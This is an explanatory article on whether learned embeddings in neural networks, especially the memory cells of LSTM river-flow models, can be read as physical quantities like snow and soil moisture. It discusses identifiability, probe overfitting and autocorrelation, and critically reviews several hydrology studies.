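# Reading Learned Embeddings as Physical Quantities When Training Data Are Scarce

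## Learned embeddings and the quantities they might stand for

A learned embedding, also called a latent or intermediate representation, is the list of numbers that a neural network computes on the way from its input to its output. Scientists who train a network to predict one quantity, such as river flow, often search its embedding for another that they did not supply, such as snow depth or soil moisture. If some of the numbers rise and fall with snow depth, scientists may interpret them as a measure of it. That interpretation can be wrong even when the network predicts river flow well, especially when training data are scarce.

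A neural network is a chain of simple functions called layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, sums the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. Splitting the chain between two layers gives an encoder h, which turns the input x into the embedding z = h(x), and a readout g, which turns the embedding into the prediction ŷ = g(z). Training adjusts the weights to bring ŷ close to the observed y. It does not compare z with any observation, so it favors an embedding that resembles something in the world only if the resemblance improves ŷ.

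Hydrologists mostly use a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which processes weather data one day at a time and carries a memory vector, the cell state, from each day to the next. Their older models also carry a memory forward, as a few named stores of water. *NeuralHydrology* (2019) compares the memory cells of an LSTM with snow and soil moisture, reports some fairly high correlations, and expresses the hope that practitioners could use them to argue about how the network would behave in unfamiliar conditions. Physicists have a more ambitious motive, which is discovery. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes latent variables as a route to it because they may be the underlying degrees of freedom of a problem, and gives examples from the structure of dark matter haloes. Wang (2026), in *Effective catchment hydrologic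 representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent*, still calls the internal representations of hydrological networks only partly interpretable in physical terms.

### Four claims about an embedding

"The network has learned snow" can mean several things. Write q for the quantity of interest. The possible claims, from weak to strong, are these:

- Information: the embedding contains information about q, so that someone who knows z can estimate q better than someone who does not.
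- Correspondence: the embedding, or some part of it, equals q after a known transformation, such as a change of units.
- Use: the network relies on that part of the embedding in predicting, so that altering it alters the output.
- Physical identity: the number has the units of q and responds to interventions as q does. Remove 10 mm of snow water from the hills, and the number falls by 10 mm and the predicted flow changes as the river would.

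Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, make similar distinctions across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science. They distinguish whether a system carries information, whether that information is useful, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system actually uses it. Under the loosest definition they review, any non-constant function of some data represents those data, and a person's heart rate represents their excitement.

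The information claim is easy to satisfy for the same reason. Snow and the embedding both depend on past temperature and precipitation, so we should expect them to be related. The usual test is a probe, a simple model (often a linear regression) trained to predict q from z. Success shows that q can be decoded from z, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that an embedding can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021) makes the same objection to early probing work on language. The later section on tests covers how to design a probe with proper controls.

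A claim that an embedding corresponds to a physical quantity needs a known translation between the two. The analyst has to restrict that translation beforehand, for example to a change of scale or a linear map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that, under mild conditions, any algorithm aligns perfectly with any deep network if the analyst may choose any translation between the algorithm's variables and the network's internal numbers. In its experiments, even networks with random, untrained weights reached near-perfect alignment scores. The physical quantity also needs careful definition. The hydrologist Keith Beven warned in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* (2005) that a modelled and a measured variable can share a name and still be different quantities. A model's soil moisture may be an average over a grid cell several metres wide, while the measured value comes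 from one small sample of earth.

Correspondence and use do not imply each other. A coordinate can match the snow exactly even if the readout does not depend on that coordinate, and a network can use snow information spread over forty cells, none of which resembles snow. Identifying a coordinate with a physical quantity requires both correspondence and use, along with evidence from interventions.

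### Why a perfect fit leaves the embedding open

Suppose the network predicts perfectly. Choose any invertible function φ, that is, one that a second function φ⁻¹ can undo. Now build another network whose embedding is z′ = φ(z) and whose readout is g(φ⁻¹(z′)). The new readout first undoes the change and then does what the old one did, so the two networks give the same prediction for every input, including inputs that neither has met. In the linear case the bookkeeping is short. If the next layer computes Wz, and M is any invertible matrix, then the embedding Mz with the weights WM⁻¹ gives

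WM⁻¹(Mz) = Wz.

A linear layer can always absorb such a matrix. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves a version of this for its class of models and advises against interpreting the coordinate values of an embedding. In an LSTM, the gates and the squashing function applied to the memory rule out many such changes. However, you can still reorder the cells, or flip a cell's sign along with the matching weights, without changing any prediction, so a cell that falls as snow builds up works as well as one that rises.

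The information claim still holds, because an invertible change destroys no information, but the correspondence claim does not, since nobody knows which φ training produced. Interventions can also mislead. For example, a river fed by 40 mm of snow water s and 60 mm of soil water w might have flow Q = 0.02s + 0.08w, or 5.6 mm per day. A network could instead hold the sum u = s + w and the difference v = s − w, and read out Q = 0.05u − 0.03v, also 5.6. Removing 10 mm of snow lowers the flow by 0.2. Lowering u by 10 with v fixed lowers it by 0.5, because that removes 5 mm from each store. Someone who had labelled u "snow" because it correlates with snow over the year would get the wrong answer, even though the network had no prediction error.

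Neither a good fit nor a successful probe shows that a model uses a quantity in its forecast. For example, if the embedding is given an extra coordinate that tracks snow exactly but has a readout weight of zero, the fit doesn't change. A probe can then easily recover snow from the embedding, but erasing the coordinate doesn't change the forecast.

Penalties on large weights, which are common in training, narrow the choice of embedding but don't make it a physical quantity. They discourage some scales, but the scale that training reaches depends on the penalty rather than on a physical unit such as millimetres. In a linear network, a penalty on the sum of squared weights also can't distinguish between rotations of the embedding, because rotating it leaves that sum unchanged.

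### A single store of water

Hydrology's simplest model shows which parts of a hidden state the data can fix. A store holds S millimetres of water, averaged over the catchment (the land area that drains to one point on the river). Rain enters at a rate P, and water leaves as flow Q in proportion to what is there:

dS/dt = P − kS,  Q = kS.

If the storage S is 100 mm and the drainage rate k is 0.05 per day, the flow Q = kS is 5 mm per day. A network given only rain and flow data could represent storage as z = cS for any positive c, with the update dz/dt = cP − kz, where P is rainfall, and the readout Q = (k/c)z. With c = 3, the state z is 300 and the readout weight is about 0.0167 per day, so the flow is still 5 mm per day. The state could also include a constant amount of extra water that never drains.

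| Internal state | Value | Update | Readout | Flow (mm/day) | Obeys dz/dt = P − Q? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = S | 100 | P − 0.05z | 0.05z | 5 | yes |
| z = 3S | 300 | 3P − 0.05z | 0.0167z | 5 | no |
| z = S + 500 | 600 | P − 0.05(z − 500) | 0.05(z − 500) | 5 | yes |

All three rows have the same k and give the same flow on every day of every record. When the rain stops, flow decays as Q(t) = Q(0)e^(−kt). After 20 dry days it has dropped from 5 to 1.84 mm per day, so k = ln(5/1.84)/20 ≈ 0.05 per day. The constant c cancels in the ratio, so the recession rate k is identifiable, meaning that the data and the model's assumptions allow only one value.

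The scale of the store becomes identifiable once the modeller imposes mass balance, so that a millimetre of rain adds exactly one millimetre to the state and a millimetre of flow removes one. That condition excludes the second row. *Quantification of drainable water storage volumes on landmasses and in river networks* (Riegger, 2020) applies the same logic to real rivers. All the water that would run out if it never rained again must be in the store now, and adding up the decaying flow gives Q/k, here 5/0.05 = 100 mm. The method needs a dry season long enough to show a clean recession. Where rain falls all year, as over the Amazon basin as a whole, Riegger had to use satellite gravity measurements, which record changes in the mass of water but not the total.

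Mass balance does not rule out the third row. Riegger's figure covers only drainable storage and depends on the assumption that an empty store produces no flow. Dralle, Hahm and colleagues (2018), in *Quantification of the seasonal hillslope water storage that does not drive streamflow*, note that a water balance cannot usually give the absolute amount of water in a catchment, partly because nobody can say where the catchment's bottom is. Hydrologists instead use dynamic storage, the amount of water above some low reference state.

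Even most dynamic storage does not directly drive a river's flow. In two small catchments in northern California, Dralle and colleagues split dynamic storage into a direct part, which determines the flow, and an indirect part, which can change without directly driving it. The indirect part was by far the larger, even at the wettest times of year. At one of the two, Elder Creek, the first 300 to 600 mm of the season's rain wets soil and weathered rock before much of it reaches the water table. The researchers needed data on rainfall and evaporation as well as flow to estimate the indirect part. To predict the flow at Elder Creek well, a network has to represent the direct storage roughly correctly, up to scale. Accurate flow predictions depend much less on how well it represents the indirect storage, which includes much of what an ecologist would call soil water.

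With several stores instead of one, the constant c becomes a matrix. *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (Sattar, Choi and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical result for a linear system with hidden state x, transition matrix A, input matrix B and output matrix C. For any invertible matrix S, replacing these matrices with SAS⁻¹, SB and CS⁻¹, and changing the noise to match, turns the hidden state into Sx but leaves the statistics of the inputs and outputs exactly the same. The eigenvalues of A, which set the rates of decay, also stay the same, as k did. The paper's main theorem is that a two-layer linear network trained only to predict future outputs learns, in its middle layer, the state estimates of the Kalman filter, the best linear estimator for such a system, up to an unknown S. A network can therefore learn a real hidden state from prediction alone,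 but a reader may still be unable to tell which coordinate stands for which quantity.

### Equifinality

Hydrologists met this problem long before they used neural networks. They call it equifinality, when different parameters or model structures fit the same observations equally well. Beven took the term from general systems theory and from geomorphology, where similar landforms can arise from different processes and histories. His version is broader than the exact algebra above because it allows for errors in rain gauges and flow records. Given those errors, models that fit slightly differently are all acceptable, and they may imply different processes in the catchment. Beven wrote that many modellers resisted the idea because science is supposed to move towards a single correct description.

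A common check is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights and see whether the internal quantities agree. Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models*, show that this check can badly understate the uncertainty in those quantities. They used a hybrid model of the global water and carbon cycles, in which neural networks supply parameters for physical equations. Observations constrain total evaporation from the land but not the transpiration fraction, which is the share that passes through plants. Ten copies trained in the ordinary way gave transpiration fractions with a spread of only 0.031, so the fraction appeared well determined. The researchers then trained ten copies with an added term that pushed their transpiration apart, using an update rule designed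 not to affect the fit. The spread rose to 0.491, and every copy still fitted the test data better than the worst of the ordinary ones. They tested a single model and a single quantity, and they regard the spread as a lower bound.

The ordinary copies agreed because they shared an architecture and a training procedure, and similar procedures tend to produce similar representations. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) call a representation statistically identifiable if retraining yields the same one each time, up to a simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if it matches a real component of the process that generated the data. There are theorems about statistical identifiability, including one in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) that holds in the limit of unlimited data and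 computation. Inferring structural identifiability from statistical identifiability requires further assumptions about the world.

Some features of a hidden state, such as the number of state variables, may be more robust than its coordinates. Wang compared conceptual water models with networks built from mass-conserving units in 513 catchments in the United States. The two approaches led to different architectures, but to the same number of state variables in 75% of the catchments.

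### Overfitting and non-identifiability

Overfitting and non-identifiability can both lead to misreading an embedding, and they need different remedies. A model overfits when it is flexible enough to fit chance features of its training data, such as measurement noise or the peculiarities of one wet decade. Its error is then larger on new data than on the training data. Non-identifiability means that several internal solutions give the same predictions, and it can occur even in a model that predicts new data perfectly. Testing on data withheld from training exposes overfitting, but it cannot distinguish between the rows of the table above, because they give the same predictions.

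More data of the same kind fixes overfitting, but whether it fixes non-identifiability depends on the cause. In the study of dynamic systems, structural identifiability concerns what unlimited, noise-free data could determine. The term goes back to Bellman and Åström, and its sense here differs from that of Nelson and colleagues. *Employing Observability Rank Conditions for Taking into Account Experimental Information a priori* explains that practical identifiability concerns what the scarce and noisy data at hand can determine. The recession rate k is structurally identifiable. One short dry spell measured with a poor gauge will give only a loose estimate of k, but ten dry summers will give a tight one. The parameter c is not structurally identifiable, so no number of summers will determine it.

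A standard way to see the difference is to fix one parameter at a series of values, refit all the others each time, and plot how good the best fit is. According to *On structural and practical identifiability* (2021), the plot is a completely flat line when the parameter is structurally non-identifiable. In the store example, fixing c at 1, 2 or 3 and refitting the readout gives the same error each time.

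The theorem of Sattar and colleagues has the same division. The gap between the network's middle layer and the true filter shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the record length, but only after the reader applies the right S, which cannot be determined from the record. In a harsher example from astronomy, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports a network that predicted planetary orbits with near-perfect precision but implied a nonsensical law of gravitation when retrained to output forces. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the failure persisted with training sets of 20 billion tokens (the units of data that such a network processes).

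A new kind of data can determine constants that more of the existing kind would leave unknown. In the store example, one reliable measurement of S would determine c, and two on different days would determine both c and a constant offset, whereas another century of flow records would determine neither.

### How many independent points a record holds

Overfitting can also occur in the probe, after the network has finished training. The usual score for a linear probe is R², the share of the variance in q that the regression accounts for. If q is pure noise, unrelated to the embedding, R² on the data used for the fit is still not zero. For p features plus an intercept and n independent points, its expected value is

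p/(n − 1),

as Soch (2025), in *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination*, proves for normally distributed noise. An embedding of 64 numbers and 100 independent measurements of snow give 64/99, or about 0.65. In many papers that would pass for a discovery. With 1,000 points the expected value falls to 0.06, and with 65 it is exactly 1. Scoring the probe on fresh data removes the illusion, provided that the fresh data really are independent of the old.

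Daily records seldom are. If a store holds 100 mm today it will hold about the same tomorrow, so tomorrow's value adds little. Kirchner (1996), in *Data Analysis Toolkit #11*, gives the general rule: when samples come faster than the system responds, many of them are redundant. For a series in which each deviation depends on the one before, with correlation ρ, he gives the effective number of independent points as

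n_eff = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

A store with k = 0.05 per day, fed by rain that varies at random from day to day, has a lag-one autocorrelation ρ of about 0.95. Ten years, or 3,650 days, then amount to about 91 independent points. A probe measures something closer to the correlation between two such series. For that case, the documentation for xskillscore's *effective_sample_size* replaces ρ with the product of the two series' autocorrelations. If both are 0.95, the ten years amount to about 180 points. The expected R² of a probe with 64 features fitted to noise is then roughly 0.35, compared with less than 0.02 if every day were independent.

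These figures are rough, and probably generous for snow, because ten years contain only ten winters. Ignoring the problem also makes significance tests unreliable. In Kirchner's simulations, a nominal 5% test for a trend gave false positives about 30% of the time when ρ was 0.5, and over 50% of the time when ρ was 0.9. Collecting more points at the same spacing does not lower the rate.

A quantity that does not change with time has at most one independent value per site. Thirty catchments with twenty years of daily flow give about 219,000 rows of training data, but only thirty values of elevation and thirty of forest cover. If the catchments are adjacent, fewer than thirty of each are independent, because neighbouring places resemble each other, as successive days do.

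## Snow and soil water in the memory of a river-flow network

The memory of an LSTM can fill and drain much as a store of water does, which is one reason hydrologists adopted it. Each memory cell holds a single number c. *Update hydrological states or meteorological forcings?* (2025) gives the standard rule for changing that number from one day to the next:

c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t g_t.

The forget gate f_t, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the previous day's value remains. The input gate i_t, also between 0 and 1, and the candidate g_t, between −1 and 1, determine the amount added that day. The network computes all three from that day's inputs and its output from the day before, using weights learned in training.

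A store that drains at 0.05 per day follows almost the same rule in daily steps, S_t = 0.95S_{t−1} + P_t. A cell would therefore track that store, up to a constant factor, if its forget gate stayed at 0.95 and its additions were proportional to rainfall. A cell could also track snow if its forget gate stayed near 1 during frost, while each snowfall added to its value, and dropped during a thaw. With the gate at 0.8, the cell would lose half its value in about three days.

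The rule does not require the memory to behave like a water store, since additions can be negative and whatever the forget gate removes need not reach the river. The network also converts memory to flow differently from a water store. It passes c_t through tanh, which keeps the result between −1 and 1, multiplies it by another gate, then sums the cells using fixed weights w_j and adds a constant b. The predicted flow can therefore never exceed b + Σ|w_j|, however much rain falls. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, calculated this ceiling for 531 rivers in the United States. More than 6,000 observed flows in the test years were above the ceilings when each river had its own network, compared with 10 when one network was used for all the rivers.

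Some later work treats the resemblance as settled. *Fine Flood Forecasts* (2025), for example, cites earlier studies to support the statement that memory cells can model reservoirs and storages. Those studies relied on comparing the cells with estimates of snow and soil water.

### Ten memory cells for each of two rivers

In *NeuralHydrology*, Frederik Kratzert and four co-authors trained one network for the Clearwater River, where 56% of precipitation falls at temperatures below freezing, and another for the Little River, which gets no snow. Each network had 10 memory cells and used 365 days of weather (precipitation, solar radiation, minimum and maximum temperature, and vapour pressure) to predict the flow on the last day. They trained the networks on 15 years of data and tested them on about 13 later years. They scored the predictions by Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is 1 for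 a perfect simulation and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the observed mean. The test scores were 0.76 for the Clearwater and 0.72 for the Little River.

The data set had no measurements of snow or soil water, so the researchers used the states of a conventional hydrological model of the same basins: the water held in snow, an upper soil store and a lower store that represents groundwater. They called this "far from optimal" and looked only for correlation with the network's states, without expecting the values to match. The network and the hydrological model both compute flow from a basin's weather, so their internal states could agree even if neither matched the actual snow on the ground.

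Several cells in each network correlated with both soil stores, and some cells in the Clearwater network correlated with snow. The researchers picked the cell with the highest snow correlation, cell 4, and called it a "snow-cell". They then used integrated gradients, a method that divides a change in the cell's value among the inputs. For input x_i and a baseline x′_i, the attribution is

(x_i − x′_i) × the average of ∂c/∂x_i on the straight path from x′ to x.

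Their baseline was an input of zeros, which for normalized data means average weather every day. In the one 365-day example they show, precipitation raised the cell's value and solar radiation lowered it, and the inputs mattered only at temperatures around or below freezing. The value grew as the weather turned cold and fell as the days warmed.

This is better evidence than the correlation alone, since a cell that only followed the calendar would not need to respond to precipitation near freezing. However, it shows how the weather affects the cell, not whether the cell affects the forecast. A second analysis traced the forecast back to the weather. The Clearwater forecasts depended on the last 10 to 20 days of weather in late summer and on the last 140 to 150 days in the melt season, which reaches back to the start of the snow. The network therefore uses the winter's weather to predict the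 spring flow, though the analysis does not show which of the ten cells carries this information.

The lower store's correlations with memory cells were clearly higher in the Little River than in the Clearwater. The lower store should matter more in the Clearwater, because baseflow, which comes mainly from groundwater, makes up about 66% of the flow there and 44% in the Little River. The researchers wrote that they could not explain this discrepancy. It may arise because a correlation measures shared timing, regardless of how much water the store contributes. Without snow to delay the water, the Little River's soil, groundwater and flow may all follow the same wet season, so a cell that follows one would also correlate with the others.

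The researchers also took the number of matching cells as a sign that the network was larger than necessary. Earlier work reported by Wang also suggests this, since models with one or two state variables and added snow units were almost as accurate as LSTMs trained on single rivers. A network with spare cells can spread one signal over several of them or hold versions of it that differ in timing.

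### Correlations that a yearly cycle can produce

Snow, soil water, temperature and sunshine all rise and fall once a year, and two things with a yearly cycle can correlate even if neither represents the other. The correlation between two yearly sine waves, measured over whole years, is the cosine of their phase difference. One month is a twelfth of a cycle, or 30 degrees, so waves a month apart correlate at cos 30° ≈ 0.87. Waves two months apart still correlate at 0.50, the level above which *NeuralHydrology* displays a correlation.

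The scoring method made this problem worse. The researchers calculated each correlation within a single 365-day sample and then averaged over samples. Differences in total snow between heavy and light winters therefore hardly affected the score, and a cell that rose by the same amount every winter could score very well.

Choosing the best cell adds to the effect. Suppose that all ten cells followed yearly sine waves with random timing. An inverted match also counts, so each cell's phase would differ from that of snow or inverted snow, whichever is closer, by 0 to 90 degrees. The smallest of ten such differences averages 90/11, or about 8 degrees, and the cosine of 8 degrees is 0.99. At least one of the ten cells would therefore usually match snow almost perfectly, even if the network tracked only the time of year.

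Real snow is harder to match than a sine wave because it stays at zero all summer. A stricter comparison would be to subtract the average yearly cycle from both the cell and the snow, then correlate what remains. That would show whether the cell is higher in snowier winters, but the test period has only about 13 winters.

Larger networks give the analyst more cells to choose from. *Decoding LSTM Memory to Reveal Baseflow Contributions* (2025) uses a network with 256 cells to study five mountain basins in New Mexico. For one basin, the researchers compared the network's internal numbers with an earlier study's estimates of where the river's water came from on 11 dates within about a year. They plotted the ten highest correlations for each of three classes of groundwater and counted a correlation above 0.60 as significant. That threshold suits one comparison chosen in advance. Even if none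 of the 256 cells had anything to do with groundwater, about 13 would be expected to pass it, with either a positive or a negative correlation. The researchers acknowledge that 11 dates give little statistical power, and call the correspondence provisional.

The difficulty remains when cells are compared with measured snow. González Planet and Juez (2026), in *Interpreting LSTM and MC-LSTM internal states with hydrological physics*, searched for snow cells in water-conserving LSTM networks for four basins in the Spanish Pyrenees. The cells they found correlated with an independent snow data set at more than 0.5 in all four basins. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variance, and a yearly cycle two months out of step with the snow data would reach it.

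### A probe for 669 British catchments

Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, trained one network with 64 memory cells on a much larger set of rivers, covering 669 catchments in Great Britain. Its inputs were precipitation, temperature, potential evapotranspiration (the evaporation that would occur if water were unlimited) and 21 fixed attributes of each catchment, such as its soil and land cover. They then fitted a linear probe to estimate soil moisture from all 64 cells rather than a single chosen one, using the same weights for every catchment and penalizing large weights to limit overfitting.

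The target came from ERA5-Land, a global data set in which a land-surface model calculates soil moisture from observed weather. That model does not use soil moisture measurements directly, so this too is a comparison between two models. The median correlations across catchments were 0.85, 0.90 and 0.89 for the three upper soil layers and 0.77 for the deepest.

For snow, Lees and colleagues fitted a separate probe to the 33 catchments where more than 5% of precipitation falls as snow, and obtained a median correlation of 0.84. They interpret this as 84% of the variance, but the proportion of variance is the square of the correlation, or about 71%. The abstract also describes the good results as R² above 0.8, but squaring the four soil medians gives 0.72, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.59. When the researchers fitted the snow probe to all 669 catchments, the penalty reduced every weight to zero, so the probe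 detected no snow signal. They attribute this to the small number of snowy catchments. Restricting the fit to those catchments also meant that the probe did not have to predict an absence of snow in places that have none.

The paper is unclear about which scores come from held-out data. According to one caption, the soil correlations come from the training period. The paper describes the snow years, 1998 to 2008, as test data in the text but as training data in a caption. This ambiguity should matter little for soil moisture, because there are 669 catchments and only 64 weights. It could matter more for snow, because the 33 snowy catchments are close together in Scotland and northern England and share the same ten winters.

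Two control experiments in the appendix help show where the soil correlations come from. In the first, the researchers fitted the probe to memory cells from one catchment and soil moisture from another. In the second, they shifted the inputs by 180 days and refitted the probe.

| Soil layer | Main text | Appendix, true pairing | Memory of another catchment | Shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
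| 0–7 cm | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Lees and colleagues concluded from the drops that the information in the memory is specific to a place and a time. But based on the squared scores, another catchment's memory still explains 66% to 71% as much variance as the right catchment's memory. Most of what the probe finds is therefore weather and season that British catchments share. Lees and colleagues note that soil moisture is highly correlated across the country and that some catchments fall within the same ERA5-Land grid cell.

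A half-year time shift turns a yearly sine wave upside down, but a refitted probe can recover it by reversing the sign of its weights. If the memory held only a smooth yearly cycle, the shifted scores would therefore be about as high as the originals. They fell to 0.39 and 0.26 in the two upper layers, so the memory must also reflect the weather of the particular year. In the deeper layers, where the shifted scores were 0.63 and 0.50, the yearly cycle and slow changes in the soil could account for more of the match.

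Tracking the year's weather does not show that the network learned soil moisture, because any running total of rain minus evaporation would do the same. Probing an LSTM with random, untrained weights would provide a useful comparison, but Lees and colleagues describe no such test. They tried different random seeds, but only as starting points for training. An untrained network could also score well. If its forget gates start with a bias of 3 and small weights, each cell keeps about 95% of its value from day to day, and so averages several weeks of weather before any training on river flow. Without this baseline, nobody can say how much of the 0.90 is due to what the network learned.

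Lees and colleagues also fitted the probe to a satellite product, ESA CCI Soil Moisture, which covers only the top few centimetres of soil and which they smoothed over seven days. The median correlation was 0.64. The correlation between the satellite product and the top layer of ERA5-Land is only 0.50, so the weaker match may be due to the satellite data as much as to the network. The probe's higher correlation with the satellite product does not show that the network's memory is a better guide to soil moisture than ERA5-Land, because the probe had 64 weights to fit to the satellite data and ERA5-Land had none.

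A high probe score does not show whether a model contains a soil store. *Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations* (2026) compares a model that has a designated store for surface soil water with neural networks that have none. A linear probe fitted to soil moisture measured at stations worked as well on the networks as on the model with the store, though the designated store reached the same correlation without any fitting. When the models ran ten days ahead, the probe carried over poorly in one of the networks, with a correlation of 0.59 ± 0.27, because the network's internal values drifted away from the states used to fit the probe.

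### The missing levels of soil water

The British probe estimated changes in soil moisture much better than the overall level. In a catchment with drier soil than the national average, the probe's estimates still fluctuated around the national average. The 60 catchments with the largest errors of this kind were wetter or drier than most. Correlation does not reflect such errors, because adding a constant to one series does not change its correlation with another.

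Lees and colleagues attributed the result to a limitation of the probe. They had fitted one linear model with a single constant term for the whole country, and argued that such a model cannot reproduce a separate level for each site. When they added each catchment's identity as an input to the probe, the errors largely disappeared. A small nonlinear probe, with layers of 20 and 10 units, also reduced the errors. They concluded that the memory contains the levels in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

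The argument about the constant term is too strong. A linear probe with one constant can give different averages at different sites if the memory cells have different averages there. The probe's failure means that no single weighted sum of the cells gave the right levels everywhere. Adding each catchment's identity lets the probe learn 669 constants directly from the soil data, so it does not strengthen the case for the network either.

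The nonlinear probe is more interesting, but the network had received soil and climate descriptors for every catchment, so its memory could contain enough information to identify each one. A flexible probe could then have learned in training which level goes with which catchment. Testing the probe on held-out catchments would help to show whether this happened, but Lees and colleagues leave that to future work.

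Levels may be hard to learn from flow because water that never drains has no effect on flow, as in the single-store example. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026) reports a similar pattern in space. Its network conserves water, and its stores follow satellite-based soil moisture closely over time, but the wettest parts of the watershed are in different places in the two. The researchers caution that the satellite product is itself partly a model, especially over snow and frozen ground.

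### A simulated catchment with known snow

Both river studies lacked the true states. Khandelwal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology*, avoided this problem by using a conventional model, SWAT, to simulate 200 years of weather, snow, soil water and flow for a watershed in Minnesota. An LSTM with 28 hidden features then learned to predict the simulated flow from the simulated weather. Because the simulated snow and soil water were known exactly, any mismatch had to come from the network.

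The researchers plotted the features that correlated best with each state. They concluded that, overall, the network was learning features that correspond to the memory of the system. But they wrote that the agreement was "not very high", and that the snow feature declined much more gradually than the real snowpack. They suggested that the network might need much more data, or that an ordinary LSTM might be unsuited to such states.

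The training data covered 120 years without measurement error, far more than any real record used in these studies, yet the best of 28 features matched only in part. Khandelwal and colleagues also built a second version in which separate networks, trained on the true snow and soil water, passed their estimates to the flow network. On the 80 test years, a version of the NSE based on absolute errors rose from 0.62 to 0.73. This gain also hints that the first network had not fully recovered both states from flow alone, since the extra information should otherwise have helped less.

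The network received only 180 days of weather at a time, which may be too short because soil water carries over from year to year. The researchers also compared features one at a time by eye instead of fitting a probe to all 28, so they would have missed information spread over several features.

### Fewer rivers and shorter records

Kratzert and his colleagues had trained the LSTM with the snow cell on a single river. He was also the lead author of the 2024 paper that advised against doing this. For that paper, he and his co-authors surveyed 150 papers published from 2021 to 2023 and found that 122 used LSTMs trained on a single river. In their own experiments, accuracy on rivers in the United States kept rising as they added rivers to the training set, up to all 531. They studied prediction and did not examine what the memory cells represent.

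Gauch, Mai and Lin (2019), in *The Proper Care and Feeding of CAMELS*, measured how accuracy falls with less training data. They trained an LSTM variant that handles static attributes separately on random sets of rivers and tested it on the same rivers in other years. They tried input windows of 10, 30, 100, 270 and 365 days of past weather and kept the best one for each amount of data. The table gives the median NSE, with the best window in brackets.

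| Rivers in training | 3 years | 6 years | 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.43 (10 days) | 0.57 (10 days) | 0.63 (30 days) |
| 26 | 0.48 (10 days) | 0.61 (30 days) | 0.64 (30 days) |
| 53 | 0.56 (30 days) | 0.64 (30 days) | 0.68 (100 days) |
| 265 | 0.65 (100 days) | 0.71 (270 days) | 0.73 (365 days) |
| 531 | 0.68 (270 days) | 0.72 (365 days) | 0.74 (365 days) |

The input windows matter as much as the scores for interpreting the memory. A network that receives ten days of weather cannot add up a winter's snowfall, because most of the winter is missing from its input. Its memory may still correlate with snow, because ten cold days in February are a good sign of snow on the ground and the static attributes include the share of precipitation that falls as snow. A probe could therefore detect snow in the memory of a network that cannot track how much has accumulated.

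The short windows are an average result for rivers across the whole country, many of which get little snow. A network trained on little data can still have a long memory. The Clearwater network was trained on only 15 years of data from one river, and its forecasts drew on about five months of weather.

Accuracy on unfamiliar rivers can fall unevenly as training basins are removed. *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers held out 17 of 87 basins, trained an LSTM on between 3 and 70 of the others, and repeated this 100 times. Accuracy on the held-out basins declined as the training set shrank from 70 basins to 20 or 30, where it was sometimes worse than with only 3. The researchers suspect that with 20 or 30 basins the network had too little data to fit a complex model reliably, and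 that with 3 it memorized patterns. If so, networks can reach similar accuracy through quite different internal solutions.

Lees and colleagues argue that a large and varied training set favours a physical solution, because learning the underlying relationships is easier than learning spurious correlations for each of hundreds of catchments. The argument is plausible, and it gives more reason to expect a physical solution in their 669-catchment network than in a network trained on one river. None of these data-quantity studies tested it directly, since they measured the accuracy of flow predictions and did not probe the memory at each training size.

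### Tests that change the software or the weather

Nagumo, Woods and Rico-Ramirez (2026) challenged the British study in *The Unreliable Narrator* after failing to reproduce their own cell states. They had kept the data and the random seed but lost the original software setup. Retraining with other versions of the software libraries gave almost the same flow forecasts, with an NSE of 0.88 ± 0.01 in one catchment, but the mean, spread and other statistics of the cell states varied noticeably. When they treated the same catchment as if it had no flow record, the forecasts varied too, and the NSE fell to 0.31 ± 0.15. They argue that researchers should show that internal states are stable before giving them physical meaning.

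This is a serious problem for a label on one cell, such as "cell 4 is snow", but less so for a probe, which can be refitted to each network to allow for cells that have changed sign or order. Lees and colleagues say their results held up under different random seeds, and the two findings are compatible. Nagumo and colleagues do not report whether a refitted probe would have found the same soil moisture in all their networks.

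Changing the weather inputs and watching the predicted flow tests more directly whether a network has learned snowmelt. Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026) did this in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models* for an LSTM that predicted flow well in 672 North American catchments. They estimated how the flow responds over time to a brief pulse in precipitation, temperature or potential evapotranspiration alone. In more than 70% of the rain-dominated catchments, a short rise in temperature increased the simulated flow even without rain. In snowy catchments, the simulated flow often responded to potential evapotranspiration as if it drove snowmelt.

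Potential evapotranspiration measures how much water the air could take up, so any effect it has should be to reduce the flow. But it rises in spring, when snow melts, so a network can use it as a sign of melting and still predict well. Bayati and colleagues list this seasonal confounding among the likely causes, along with networks' tendency to learn simple shortcuts. Their result weakens the argument that the physical solution is the easiest one for a network trained on hundreds of catchments. The memory could still contain a snow store, but one that responded to the wrong variable would fail once that variable stopped tracking the melt, as it might in a warmer climate.

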